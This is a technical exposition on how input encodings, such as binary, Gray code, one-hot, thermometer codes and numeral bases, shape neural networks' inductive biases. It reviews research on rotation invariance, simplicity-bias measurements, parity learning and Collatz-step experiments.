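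Replacing a bit with its XOR with another bit is not a rotation in either coding, because rotations preserve distances and this replacement does not. For example, the map from (b₁, b₂) to (b₁, b₁ ⊕ b₂) leaves 00 unchanged and turns 11 into 10, so two codes that differed in two places now differ in one. The conversion from binary to Gray code consists of such replacements.

For a finite set of codes, a rotation connects two encodings exactly when the inner product of every pair of codes, including each code with itself, is the same in both encodings. If one encoding has fewer entries, it can be padded with zeros, but the scale of the starting weights has to stay fixed. Many programs set that scale according to the number of inputs, so padding would otherwise change it.

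The test shows how much an encoding lets a network distinguish. The sixteen codes for the numbers 0 to 15 can be reassigned among those numbers in about 21 trillion ways, counting the one that changes nothing.

| Encoding | Reassignments that are rotations |
|---|---|
| One-hot | 20,922,789,888,000 (all of them) |
| Binary or Gray, +1/−1 | 384 |
| Binary or Gray, 0/1 | 24 |
| Thermometer, +1/−1 | 2 |
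| Thermometer, 0/1 | 1 |

For +1/−1 codes, the inner product is the number of bits minus twice the Hamming distance, so a reassignment must preserve all distances to go undetected. With four bits, the only reassignments that do this permute the bits (24 ways), flip any subset of them (16 ways), or combine the two. With 0/1 codes, only the permutations go undetected. For +1/−1 thermometer codes, the only undetectable change is reversing the whole number line, and for 0/1 thermometer codes there is none. One-hot codes are all equally far apart, and every reassignment permutes the network's inputs, so none can be detected. This is why an untrained network with one-hot inputs has no bias toward evenness.

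A re-encoding that fails the test may matter, but its effect could still be small, so an experiment has to measure it.

### When the training data do not change either

So far the rotation has applied to training and test inputs together. If a transformation happens to leave the training data exactly as they were, a stronger conclusion follows. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, write L(D, w) for the rating that a learner gives to an input w after training on a dataset D. Let τ be a transformation with two properties: τ(D) = D, and L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). Then

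L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

The learner must give the input and its transform the same rating, even if the correct answers differ. When training involves randomness, the two ratings have the same distribution, so they agree on average but may differ in a single run.

They apply this to *identity effects*, rules that depend on whether two things are the same. Suppose AA, GG and LL are good words and AG, LM and GL are bad. Most people conclude at once that YY is good and YZ is bad, although neither letter appears in the examples. Let τ swap Y and Z in the second position of a word. Then τ turns YY into YZ but leaves the training words unchanged. If the letters are one-hot encoded, τ permutes the input vector by swapping two entries. A learner that is invariant to permutations must therefore give YY and YZ the same rating, so at least one of the ratings is wrong. *Which Learning Algorithms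 Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) made an earlier version of this argument and showed that adding hidden layers to a feedforward network doesn't help.

If the letters have random codes that are perpendicular to each other and equal in length, τ is still a rotation but no longer a permutation. The theorem then covers gradient descent with an L2 penalty but not with an L1 penalty.

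The result can fail when the codes overlap. If Y shares an active bit with A and Z doesn't, Y and Z have different inner products with A, so no rotation can swap Y and Z while keeping A fixed. What the network learns about A then affects Y and Z differently. Overlap makes generalization possible but doesn't guarantee that it will be correct.

### The experiment with two-letter words

Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested this on two-letter words, with a target rating of 1 if the letters matched and 0 otherwise. The training set had 72 words: the 24 matching words from AA to XX and 48 random non-matching ones. They held out Y and Z, and tested on YY, ZZ, YZ, ZY, EY and SZ, plus two training words as a check.

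Each letter was a vector of 26 numbers in one of three encodings: one-hot, random perpendicular vectors, or a *distributed* code with three randomly chosen bits set to 1. Every combination of network and encoding had 40 runs, each with new training words and, for the two random encodings, new codes.

The feedforward networks had one, two or three hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. They trained for 5,000 passes through the data with plain gradient descent, starting from normally distributed weights. With the distributed code, the networks on average rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, which is partial generalization. With one-hot and random perpendicular codes, the ratings of new words showed no pattern. All the networks with two or three hidden layers learned the training words almost perfectly, so a failure to fit the examples does not explain the lack of pattern.

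The second group were long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which read the two letters in turn and multiply each by the same weights. Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained networks with one to three layers of 32 units, using Adam. Again only the distributed code allowed any generalization, but the effect was much weaker. Only the one-layer LSTM had a consistently lower loss on the test words as a whole with the distributed code than with the other two codes.

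The LSTMs were trained with Adam, which is invariant to permutations, so the theory predicts their failure with one-hot codes. But Adam is not generally invariant to rotations, so the theory doesn't explain why the LSTMs also failed with random perpendicular codes. Breaking an invariance evidently isn't enough to make a network learn the right rule.

Sharing weights between the two letters does not solve the problem either. Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove a version of their result for networks that do this, provided the networks are trained with gradient descent and without a penalty on the input weights. They also construct failures for any letter code with at least 26 entries. The 24 training letters leave at least two dimensions unused, so the unused space contains perpendicular vectors α and β of equal length. A network that satisfies the rotation theorem gives the pairs (α, α) and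 (α, β) the same rating. These vectors usually don't encode letters, so it is debatable whether the network should handle them.

D'Inverno, Brugiapaglia and Ravanelli (2025), in *Generalization limits of Graph Neural Networks in identity effects learning*, study the question in networks that process graphs. The limitation applies to a combination of encoding, training method and data, not to neural networks in general. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) discusses a related task by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which a network is trained to copy even binary numbers and then tested on odd ones. Standard feedforward networks usually fail because the last digit was never 1 in training. People tend to apply the same copying operation to every digit, and the paper argues for building this kind of structure into the architecture as an alternative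 to overlapping codes.

### What invariance costs in training examples

A rotation-invariant learner performs equally well on a task and on every rotated version of it. This is a disadvantage when the target is *sparse*, meaning that it depends on only a few of the d inputs. For example, rotation can turn a target that equals the first input into a weighted sum of all d inputs. The learner can't treat the original target as simpler than the rotated one, even though the original has one relevant input and the rotated one has d.

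Warmuth and colleagues turn this into a bound with a neat construction. Take d examples that are perpendicular to each other, with entries of +1 and −1 and a first entry that always equals the label. The labels are independent coin flips. With d = 4, one such dataset is:

| Input | Label | Rotated input |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 1, −1, 1) | −1 | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| (−1, −1, 1, 1) | −1 | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
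| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 2) |

After two examples, a learner that looks for a single input equal to the label can already rule out the second and fourth inputs. The rotated inputs, by contrast, are the same whatever the labels are. The first two rows give no hint about the third label, which is still a coin flip. The best prediction for an unseen example is therefore 0, with a squared error of 1. Since a rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions in both encodings, it can't do better on the original inputs either. After k examples, its expected squared error, averaged over all d, is at least

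1 − k/d.

A "spindly" network gets around this bound by replacing each weight wᵢ of a linear unit with the square uᵢ². Gradient descent then changes uᵢ in proportion to uᵢ itself, so weights that have begun to grow do so faster than the rest. With d inputs between 0 and 1 and k examples, the expected error of this network is about (log d)/k. For a 0/1 version of the problem with 1,024 inputs and 100 examples, (log d)/k is about 0.07, while a rotation-invariant learner has an average error of at least 0.23, barely below the 0.25 from always answering ½.

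The idea goes back to Andrew Ng, who showed in 2004 that logistic regression with an L1 penalty can need fewer examples than rotation-invariant learners by a factor proportional to d. Li and colleagues found a larger gap for convolution. Their inputs are random normal vectors, and each is labeled by whether its first half has a larger sum of squares than its second. Any rotation-invariant learner needs at least on the order of d² examples, while a suitable two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on d.

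Switching to Adam removes rotation invariance but leaves permutation invariance, which can also increase the number of examples needed. Li and colleagues consider a row of d pixels with two white ones, which are either adjacent or separated by one pixel. With few examples, there is often a permutation that leaves every training image unchanged but turns an adjacent test pair into a separated one. The learner must then treat the two alike, just as it must with YY and YZ. Any permutation-invariant learner needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter, or 300 examples for 3,000 pixels. A convolutional network that perfectly fits nine examples learns the task with 99% probability, whatever the number of pixels.

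The bound 1 − k/d says nothing once there are as many examples as inputs, which is the usual situation in practice. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, show that noisy labels make the cost persist. If the data contain m copies of d perpendicular inputs, and the label is the first input plus noise of variance σ², the error beyond the unavoidable noise is at least

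((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m).

With σ² = 1, nine copies of each input and a large d, this is about 0.1. The spindly network passes close to the sparse target before it begins to fit the noise, so stopping early gives a much smaller error. A rotation-invariant learner learns the signal and the noise at the same rate. Adam and AdaGrad do worse because their paths bend away from sparse targets and they fit the noise first.

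Noise can arise even when the data are sound. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies yes/no labels whose probability depends on s of the d inputs. Rotation invariance does no harm if the learner sees the true probabilities and has more examples than inputs. If it sees only yes/no labels drawn with those probabilities, a rotation invariant learner's excess loss after n examples is at least of order (d − 1)/n, while a spindly network's is at most of order s(log d)/n. With 10,000 inputs of which five matter, the ratio of these bounds is about 200, ignoring their unknown constants.

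### Whitening the inputs

Researchers often rescale inputs before training, and this changes which re-encodings a network can detect. *Standardizing* subtracts each input's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Flipping a 0/1 bit then only reverses the sign of the standardized input, so a rotation-invariant learner can no longer detect the flip.

*Whitening* goes further and also removes the correlations between inputs. If μ is the mean of the inputs and Σ their covariance matrix, the whitened input is

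z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ).

Suppose another researcher first re-encodes x as Ax + b, where A is any invertible matrix, and then whitens the result. The new whitened input is Mz, with

M = (AΣAᵀ)^(−1/2) A Σ^(1/2).

Multiplying out gives MMᵀ = I, so M is a rotation. So after whitening, a rotation-invariant learner can't detect any invertible linear re-encoding, with or without a shift. It can still distinguish binary from Gray code, because converting between them uses XOR, which is not linear over the real numbers.

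This invariance can erase useful information. Except at the ends, each one-hot bit is the difference between two neighboring thermometer bits, so a linear map and a shift convert one encoding into the other. If the numbers 0 to 15 are equally common, whitening makes their thermometer codes all equally far apart. The code for 6 is then no closer to the code for 7 than to the code for 15, so the distances no longer reflect numerical order, as they did in thermometer encoding but not in one-hot.

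The same thing happens to any linearly independent set of inputs. If the total number of training and test inputs is no greater than the number of dimensions, whitening them all together makes every pair equally far apart. Swapping two test inputs is then a rotation that leaves the training data unchanged, so a rotation-invariant learner's predictions for the two must be the same on average, and it can't generalize at all. With many more examples than dimensions, the distances between whitened inputs still vary, and generalization suffers less.

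Some optimizers have a similar effect without changing the inputs. Newton's method adjusts each step for the curvature of the loss. Li and colleagues prove that it makes a fully connected network invariant to every invertible linear re-encoding if the first-layer weights start at zero and the matrix of curvatures is invertible. Natural gradient descent, which also corrects for curvature, is invariant to smooth changes in how a network expresses its weights. Warmuth and colleagues point out that it therefore performs the same on a spindly network as on an ordinary one, and loses the spindly network's advantage on sparse targets.

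## Checking a simplicity measurement made on truth tables

A single XOR can change the meaning of the best-known evidence for simplicity bias. That evidence comes from networks with seven-bit inputs, which are small enough for researchers to write down each function in full.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues used ten layers of 40 units with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that let them vary the strength of the bias. Both teams listed the 128 inputs in ascending order, from 0000000 to 1111111, and plotted each truth table's frequency in 10⁸ random draws against its complexity score K.

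The score is a version of the Lempel–Ziv count from the hand calculations above. For a table with N entries,

K = log₂N × (average number of pieces, reading forwards and backwards),

except that a constant table scores log₂N. With seven bits each piece counts for 7, so a constant table scores 7 and the alternating table for "odd" scores 21.

The functions that came up often all had low scores, and the points on the plot lie below the line 2^(−aK + b). Ranked by frequency, the functions also follow a simple curve with no adjustable constants,

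P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸),

where r is the rank. This gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. If the curve continues through the functions too rare to sample, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Even for the tanh network with the weakest bias, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

In the *Peer Review File* published with the 2025 article, one referee calls the setting "extremely restricted" and proposes a title limiting the claim to ten-layer networks on seven bits. The reply is that 2¹²⁸ functions leave plenty of room for overfitting, and that much wider networks give similar results. This answers the complaint about the small problem size well, but none of the three referees asks how the result depends on the input encoding, and testing wider networks doesn't answer that question.

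### Agreement among the complexity measures

Mingard and colleagues write that other complexity measures give similar results, "so there is nothing fundamental about this particular ...". The evidence is fairly broad. Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated their plot with four other measures and found the same pattern each time:

- *Entropy* depends only on the fraction of ones in the truth table. It is 1 when half the entries are ones and 0 when the table is constant.
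- *Boolean expression complexity* is the number of operations in a short formula built from AND, OR and NOT.
- *Generalization complexity* is the fraction of single-bit flips that change the output plus the fraction of two-bit flips that do.
- The *critical sample ratio* is the fraction of inputs at which at least one single-bit flip changes the output.

The measures correlated with one another across the functions the network produced. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a table with only one or two ones scores low on all of them. On tables with equal numbers of ones and zeros, the measures can disagree badly. The scores below are for three such functions of five bits. The row for formulas gives the number of ANDed groups in the shortest formula that joins such groups with OR. A single bit counts as a group.

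| Measure | Second-to-last bit is 1 | Last two bits are equal | Odd number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel–Ziv score K | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Groups in the shortest formula | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Generalization complexity | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Critical sample ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Entropy and the critical sample ratio each give parity the same score as a function that returns a single input bit. Generalization complexity gives parity the same score as a comparison of two bits, because flipping two bits at once never changes parity. So the measures agree on average over many functions, but they can disagree on a particular one.

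Even perfect agreement between the measures would not test the encoding, because those based on bit flips, formulas or the ascending order of the table all depend on the same seven bits that the network reads. Entropy ignores the inputs, but the other measures can all change together when the inputs are re-encoded, as six of them did when the numbers 0 to 15 were converted from binary to Gray code.

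### A simple table that never appeared

The *Supplementary Information* to the 2025 article by Mingard, Rees and colleagues describes a function that exposes this dependence. Its truth table, over five input bits, is 1001 repeated eight times. The table is obviously regular and scores only 20, yet the function never came up in 10⁸ random draws. Their example of a simple function, 0011 repeated eight times, also scores 20. Networks trained on 16 of the 32 inputs could learn the 0011 function but generalized much less well on the 1001 function.

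This is consistent with the bound, which limits how probable a complex function can be but allows a simple one to be rare. Mingard and colleagues call such functions "low-K low-P". They cite a general argument that these functions must arise from unusually simple settings of the weights, so together they can have only a small share of the total probability. The argument applies to many kinds of systems besides networks, but it doesn't show which simple functions will be rare in this one.

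When the inputs are listed in ascending order, their last two bits cycle through 00, 01, 10 and 11. A truth table that repeats 0011 therefore copies the second-to-last bit, while one that repeats 1001 outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal. A network with no hidden layer can compute the first function but not the second. The Lempel–Ziv score doesn't reflect this difference because it treats both patterns as repeated four-character blocks.

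Now change the encoding. Call the old bits b₄b₃b₂b₁b₀, keep the first four, and replace the last with

c₀ = b₁ ⊕ b₀.

This puts the last two bits into Gray code. It loses no information, because b₀ can be recovered as b₁ ⊕ c₀. The last two old bits are equal exactly when c₀ is 0, so the task now depends on one bit instead of a comparison of two. Its truth table, in ascending order of the new codes, is 10 repeated sixteen times. Its score falls from 20 to 15, and its average sensitivity falls from 2 to 1.

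Another task has to take its place. If the five bits represent the numbers 0 to 31, these are three tasks before and after the change:

| Task | Table in the old encoding | Table in the new encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 10, sixteen times | 1001, eight times |
| Remainder 0 or 3 when divided by 4 | 1001, eight times | 10, sixteen times |
| Remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4 | 1100, eight times | 1100, eight times |

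With the new codes, the network is exactly as unlikely to compute evenness as it was to compute the second task with the original codes, because only the codes have changed.

The exact probability that the network produces the 1001 table is unknown. If a function doesn't appear in N independent draws, its probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ here. Coin flips would produce any given 32-entry table with probability 2⁻³², about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the network could still produce this one up to 130 times as often as coin flips do. The table's absence from the sample shows that its probability is low for its score, but not that the network is biased against it.

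A low prior doesn't make a function unlearnable either. Mingard and colleagues trained seven-bit networks on 100 of the 128 possible inputs and found that they generalized well on the function whose truth table is 1001 repeated 32 times. They also generalized well on parity, on which the five-bit networks had done worse than chance. The researchers suggest that the larger training set is part of the reason.

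Mingard and colleagues consider the order of the inputs and argue that a much more complex ordering would itself take many bits to specify. That is a reasonable objection to a scrambled order, but a single XOR takes very few bits to describe.

### Re-encoding permutes the prior

The swap between evenness and the second task follows from a general rule. If a re-encoding r maps the set of all n-bit strings onto itself, it changes a task's encoded function from f to f′(z) = f(r⁻¹(z)), and the task's prior probability from P(f) to P(f′).

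The change from f to f′ is one-to-one, because applying r to the inputs of f′ recovers f. Every function of n bits is also the f′ of some function f. The re-encoding therefore reassigns the probabilities among the tasks but leaves the list of probabilities unchanged.

A network that learns a task from the new codes also goes through the same training steps as one that learns f′ from ordinary binary strings. If f′ is hard for the network to learn, the task is now hard too, no matter how easy it was before.

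The ranked curve above plots this list, so it is identical under every such re-encoding. It is good evidence that the prior is extremely uneven, but by itself it is not evidence about simplicity. The plot of probability against Lempel–Ziv score doesn't change either, provided the researcher lists each truth table in ascending order of the codes the network reads. The points stay in place, and only the tasks they represent change. The experiments therefore support a bias towards functions that are simple in the network's input coordinates. Whether that is also a bias towards simple tasks depends on who chose the coordinates and how.

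The re-encoding can be far more drastic than one XOR. There are 601,080,390 five-bit truth tables with sixteen ones, and some re-encoding turns each of them into the string 10 repeated sixteen times. So any task with equally many yes and no answers, however patternless, can have the same prior probability as a function that depends on a single input bit. If we choose the re-encoding at random, all these tasks have the same expected probability, a result closely related to the no-free-lunch theorems.

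The rule holds only if the new codes are the same set of vectors as the old ones. Writing the bits as −1 and +1, or turning each string into a one-hot vector, gives the network different vectors, so the list of probabilities can change as well. This is why the constant function 0 went from probability one half to zero in the network with a single weight.

### The bias towards unbalanced tables

A re-encoding that permutes the input strings reorders the entries of a truth table without changing how many of them are ones. A bias towards tables with few ones or few zeros therefore remains after any such re-encoding. Such tables usually have low Lempel–Ziv scores, so this bias produces some of the downward slope in the plots whichever of these encodings is used.

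Imbalance between zeros and ones also affects the training experiments. To get targets with a range of scores, Mingard and colleagues took truth tables with every possible number of ones and randomly shuffled each table's entries. They note that this heavily favors targets with both low Lempel–Ziv complexity and low entropy, so the simple targets in their main plot of test error against complexity are mostly unbalanced. On a target with three ones among 128 entries, a learner that always answers 0 is wrong about 2% of the time.

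The evidence from shuffled, unbalanced tables is less sensitive to the encoding than one might expect, since shuffled tables look much the same after another shuffle. But it is also evidence for a less interesting bias, because doing well on these tables doesn't show that a network can find a pattern in the bits.

Two other results are better evidence for a bias towards regular patterns, because a preference for unbalanced tables can't explain them. Mingard and colleagues report that random networks produced 0101… much more often than the average table with equal numbers of ones and zeros. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on balanced targets and found that the test error still rose with the target's complexity score. However, re-encoding the inputs can change which tasks these results apply to.

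Another problem is that, in a series of training experiments, Valle Pérez and colleagues took the targets from random draws of the network itself. Such targets are likely to be functions that the network readily computes, whatever their Lempel–Ziv scores. The networks generalized even on some targets with the maximum score, and Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that the networks' bias reflects a stronger notion of complexity than Lempel–Ziv does. They may be right, but the selection of targets could also produce this result.

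### One quantum circuit, four encodings

The clearest demonstration that encoding can change the kind of bias comes from quantum networks. In *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, Pointing (2024) applied the method of random draws to circuits that process a quantum state. An encoder turns the input bits into the state, which is a list of numbers called *amplitudes* that determine the probabilities of the possible measurement results. A circuit with adjustable parameters then transforms the state, and a measurement gives the answer.

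Pointing compared four encoders:

| Encoding | How it uses the bits | Bias before training | Can express every function of three bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Gives each string its own basis state | None | Yes |
| Amplitude | Makes the bits themselves the amplitudes, then rescales | Towards low Lempel–Ziv scores | No, parity is missing |
| ZZ feature map | Puts the bits, and products computed from pairs of them, into rotation angles | Towards unbalanced tables and parity | Yes |
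| Random ReLU | Applies a random transformation and a ReLU, then rescales | Towards unbalanced tables | Yes |

Pointing proves that basis encoding gives no bias in any circuit that can express every function, whatever the design of the circuit's adjustable part. This is consistent with the rotation test, because basis encoding is a one-hot encoding of the strings.

Amplitude encoding fails on parity because measurement probabilities are quadratic in the amplitudes. If the amplitudes are the input bits, the circuit's yes/no answer depends on the sign of a quadratic polynomial in those bits, and no quadratic polynomial has the right sign for the parity of three bits on every input. So the only encoding with a clear bias towards low Lempel–Ziv scores also lost expressive power.

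With the ZZ feature map, which its designers built to favor parity, the network did favor parity, even though parity scores high on both Lempel–Ziv complexity and entropy. The network then generalized well on parity and poorly on simple balanced functions such as 0101…. More generally, Pointing found that functions that came up often in random draws had lower test error after training.

Some of these differences would not have been visible from Lempel–Ziv scores alone. In every encoding except basis encoding, functions with low scores came up more often, which looks like simplicity bias. Only further tests on functions with low Lempel–Ziv scores but high entropy showed that two of the encodings mainly favored unbalanced tables.

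The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because amplitude encoding needs fewer qubits than basis encoding, which makes the adjustable circuit smaller. The four encodings also produce different sets of vectors, so the permutation rule doesn't apply, and changing the encoding can change the list of probabilities as well as which task gets which probability. Still, the same family of circuits showed no bias with one encoding and a different kind of bias with each of the other three, and nothing in general prevents the encoding from changing the bias of classical networks too.

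### Parity and the number of relevant bits

Researchers often use parity as a hard test for networks because they can adjust its difficulty. A *k-parity* is the parity of k of the d input bits, and the learner must find which ones. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) surveys this work. Barak and colleagues found in 2022 that standard networks learn sparse parities, those with small k, after roughly d^O(k) training steps, with little visible progress until a sudden improvement. In 2025, Shoshani and Shamir proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer fail on fixed parities, with guarantees that strengthen exponentially with k.

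All these results count relevant bits in a particular encoding, and XORs can change the count. Write the input as a column x of d bits and mark the relevant ones by a column h, so that the label is the sum of the entries of x selected by h, modulo 2. Re-encode the input as x′ = Ax, where A is a table of zeros and ones with an inverse modulo 2. The label is then the parity of the new bits selected by

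h′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀh.

The re-encoding turns every parity into another parity, and for any nonzero h there is an A that gives h′ a single nonzero entry. A 10-parity can therefore become a task of reading one bit, and a single-bit task can become a parity of many bits. The re-encoding doesn't change the labels, so label noise doesn't interfere. If the original strings were all equally likely, the new ones are too.

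A *statistical query* algorithm, which learns only from approximate averages over the data, needs exponentially many queries to learn a worst-case parity. This hardness result still holds under a fixed A, because A only permutes the 2^d parities and so leaves the whole class equally hard. The same guarantee does not extend to the class of sparse parities. Someone who already knows the relevant bits can choose an A that makes the task easy, but a learner who doesn't know them gains nothing on average from a random A.

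Paren's own experiments compare ordinary fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) with small transformers. The relevant bits are a random half of the input, and in some experiments a fraction of the labels are wrong. The transformers were more robust to noise than the MLPs but did poorly on long parities, while the MLPs improved steadily with more data. Paren interprets this as a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. Paren reports that *Peters and colleagues* (2026) similarly found this bias to be so extreme that researchers can construct noisy datasets on which transformers fail.

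Most surprisingly, with training fixed at 10,000 steps, more distinct examples could lower a transformer's final accuracy. In one comparison, Paren doubled the network's width and the number of steps and raised the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000, and the results got worse. Accuracy on the training set also stayed low, so the larger dataset had slowed learning. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, the effect shrank but did not disappear. A complexity score for the target function alone can't explain this, because the function was equally complex throughout.

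The comparison between architectures is harder to interpret. For a given width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, and it used a different learning rate and more regularization. The input encoding also differed, since the MLP received each bit as a number in a vector and the transformer received it as a token in a sequence. Paren points out that both had access to the complete input, so missing information can't explain the difference in apparent simplicity bias, but the encoding may account for some of it.

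Paren also lists many competing definitions of a simple feature, including low frequency, few pieces in the decision boundary and easy extraction from an untrained network, and expects them to be highly correlated in practice. That is plausible for a single encoding, but such a correlation wouldn't show that any of the definitions ranks features the same way after an XOR re-encoding.

### Checks for a plot of probability against complexity

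A weak correlation may mean only that the network and the complexity measure used different binary digits for the inputs, so this should be checked first.

The next step is to find out which functions the network can compute, because a limit on these can by itself create an apparent simplicity bias. Pointing found such a bias in a quantum circuit with basis encoding that couldn't express every function, although basis encoding gives no bias in a circuit that can. This is little concern for the seven-bit experiments. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that their network could express almost every function, and the ten-layer network of Mingard and colleagues can provably express all of them.

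The lowest points on the plot may overstate how probable those functions are. A function that appears once in 10⁸ draws gets an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸, even if its real probability is far lower. Suppose a network has 10¹² rare functions with a probability of 10⁻¹³ each. Together they account for a tenth of all draws, so about ten million draws will land on one of them. Nearly all of the rare functions drawn will appear just once, and the plot will overstate their probabilities by a factor of 100,000. Valle Pérez and colleagues removed the functions that appeared once from their main plot for this reason.

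A plot of the sample omits functions that never appeared, so it can look as if every simple function were common. One can find the exceptions by listing the truth tables with low complexity scores and checking whether each is in the sample, which would reveal, for example, that 1001 was missing. A missing function may still be more probable than chance. Mingard and colleagues estimate a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for even the simplest functions in the seven-bit tanh network with the weakest bias, which is far too low to expect them in 10⁸ draws.

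Testing the effect of the encoding requires no new draws. One can apply the same permutation to the entries of every saved truth table and recalculate the scores. The frequencies stay the same, and the new scores are those the tasks would have in another encoding. A good test includes both a mild permutation, such as the one that replaces the last bit with an XOR, and a random one. Under a random permutation, most of the remaining slope will come from the preference for unbalanced tables.

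The next step is to repeat the plot using only tables with equal numbers of ones and zeros. If a slope remains in the original order but disappears under the random permutation, the network is biased towards patterns in its input bits. For a training experiment, the corresponding check is to choose balanced targets by a rule that doesn't involve the network, and to train on each in at least two encodings.

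## Designing a re-encoding experiment: whole numbers in different bases

Training a network on the same task in two encodings shows the effect of the encoding only if nothing else differs between the runs. This is hard to achieve with whole numbers, because moving from base 10 to base 2 more than triples the number of digits and reduces the set of symbols from ten to two. If the network also answers in the new base, its output changes too.

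### The procedure

The experimenter chooses the numbers, works out the correct answers, and splits everything into training and test sets before writing any number in a base. Every encoding then gets the same examples in the same order. The architecture, the optimizer and the amount of training also stay fixed. A learning rate that suits one base may not suit another, so it is fairest to try the same short list of rates in every base. Each base also needs several runs with different seeds.

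The most useful control is a *random relabelling*, which keeps the same set of codes, with the same lengths and symbols, but assigns them to the numbers at random, so that 14 might get the numeral for 902. If e is the encoding and π is a random one-to-one map of the range of numbers onto itself, the number x gets the code e(π(x)). The digits then no longer reflect the number's value, so any remaining accuracy must come from guessing common answers or memorizing individual numbers. For numbers up to a trillion, a table of π would be too large to store, but a cipher that maps the range onto itself can be used instead.

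Milder relabellings help to locate an effect:

| Relabelling | What stays the same | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the digits, in the same way at every position | Everything a standard transformer can detect | No change beyond the variation between seeds |
| Rename the digits differently at each position | Lengths, symbols, and which digit stands where | Slower learning, if the network reuses what it learns about a digit at several positions |
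| Deal out whole codes at random | The set of codes and how common each answer is | Guessing and memorization only |

The first row is a check on the experiment. A standard transformer starts with an independent random vector for each symbol, so renaming the symbols only permutes its weights, and Adam's updates don't depend on the order of the weights. If the accuracy changes, there is probably a bug.

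Finally, the experiment should report the order of learning as well as the final accuracy. This means recording which numbers the network gets right at regular points in training, grouped by a property of the numbers rather than of their codes. Networks trained on two encodings can reach different accuracies even though they learn the same things in the same order, or the same accuracy after learning different things.

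### The Collatz task in 56 bases

Charton and Narayanan followed much of this procedure, though without a random relabelling. Their task, the *long Collatz step*, starts from an odd number n. As long as the number is odd, replace it with (3n + 1)/2. Then halve it until it is odd again. Starting from 7, this gives 11, 17, 26 and then 13, so the answer is 13. If the first loop takes k steps and the second takes k′, the answer is

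((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2^(k′).

For n = 7, k is 3 and k′ is 1.

The networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, had the same architecture and saw about 300 million examples each. Accuracy on 100,000 test numbers ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7%, and even bases did clearly better. All of them except base 38 reached at least 88%, and base 33 was the only odd base that did. A random relabelling would have given nearly zero accuracy in every base, because no answer is common and the training examples cover less than 0.1% of the possible inputs, so even the base 3 network had learned something substantial.

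The accuracies in the odd bases clustered around a few values, and during training they jumped from one value to the next. At each jump, a network learned all the numbers with a particular pair of loop lengths, k and k′. The last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of a number determine its pair.

| Accuracy | Newly learned loop lengths (k, k′) | Binary endings | Some bases that stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|
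| 25% | (1, 1) | 001 | 3 |
| 37.5% | (2, 1) | 1011 | 11 |
| 56% | (1, 2), (3, 1) | 1101, 00111 | 5, 13, 19 |
| 72% | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 00101, 10011, 101111 | 21, 27, 31 |

The networks for all the bases learned these classes in the same order. The base 15 and base 17 networks both got about 82% of the 100,000 test numbers right, and one was right where the other was wrong on only 2,048 of them. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about 30,000.

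Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the task. A number's last binary digits give its remainder after division by a power of two, and that remainder is the same whatever base the number is written in. The base affects how much a network learns from a given amount of training, but not which numbers are easiest for it.

However, the networks may share this order either because the classes they learn first are simple or because those classes are common. The loop lengths k and k′ occur together in a fraction 2^−(k+k′) of the odd numbers, so the classes that take more binary digits to recognize are also rarer in the training data. To test the role of frequency, Charton and Narayanan made long first loops more common in training. The networks for even bases still learned, though many did worse, while those for odd bases fell to about 1% accuracy or less. More examples of the rare classes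 are evidently not enough to improve learning, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right.

The errors depend on the base. In most odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were exactly the correct answer multiplied by a power of two, as if the network had stopped halving too soon. The correct answer is always odd, but the last digit shows this only in an even base. Many wrong answers in even bases were therefore close to such a multiple but off by a small odd number. In base 26, the difference was usually 1, 13 or 169. Two networks can thus succeed on nearly the same inputs and still compute different functions, because their wrong answers differ.

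Charton and Narayanan trained separate networks to convert between bases, and almost all of them failed, apart from easy cases such as base 4 to base 2. They conclude that this refutes the idea that the odd-base networks first convert their input to binary. The result is evidence against full conversion, but the last three binary digits are enough to recognize the class the base 3 network learned. They didn't test whether a network can extract only those digits.

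They also trained networks to output just k and k′. Because these small numbers look much the same in every base, this comes closer to isolating the input encoding. The gap between bases widened. Networks for bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 got everything right, while every odd-base network got 25% right by always answering (1, 1). So the output format can't be the main reason even bases do better.

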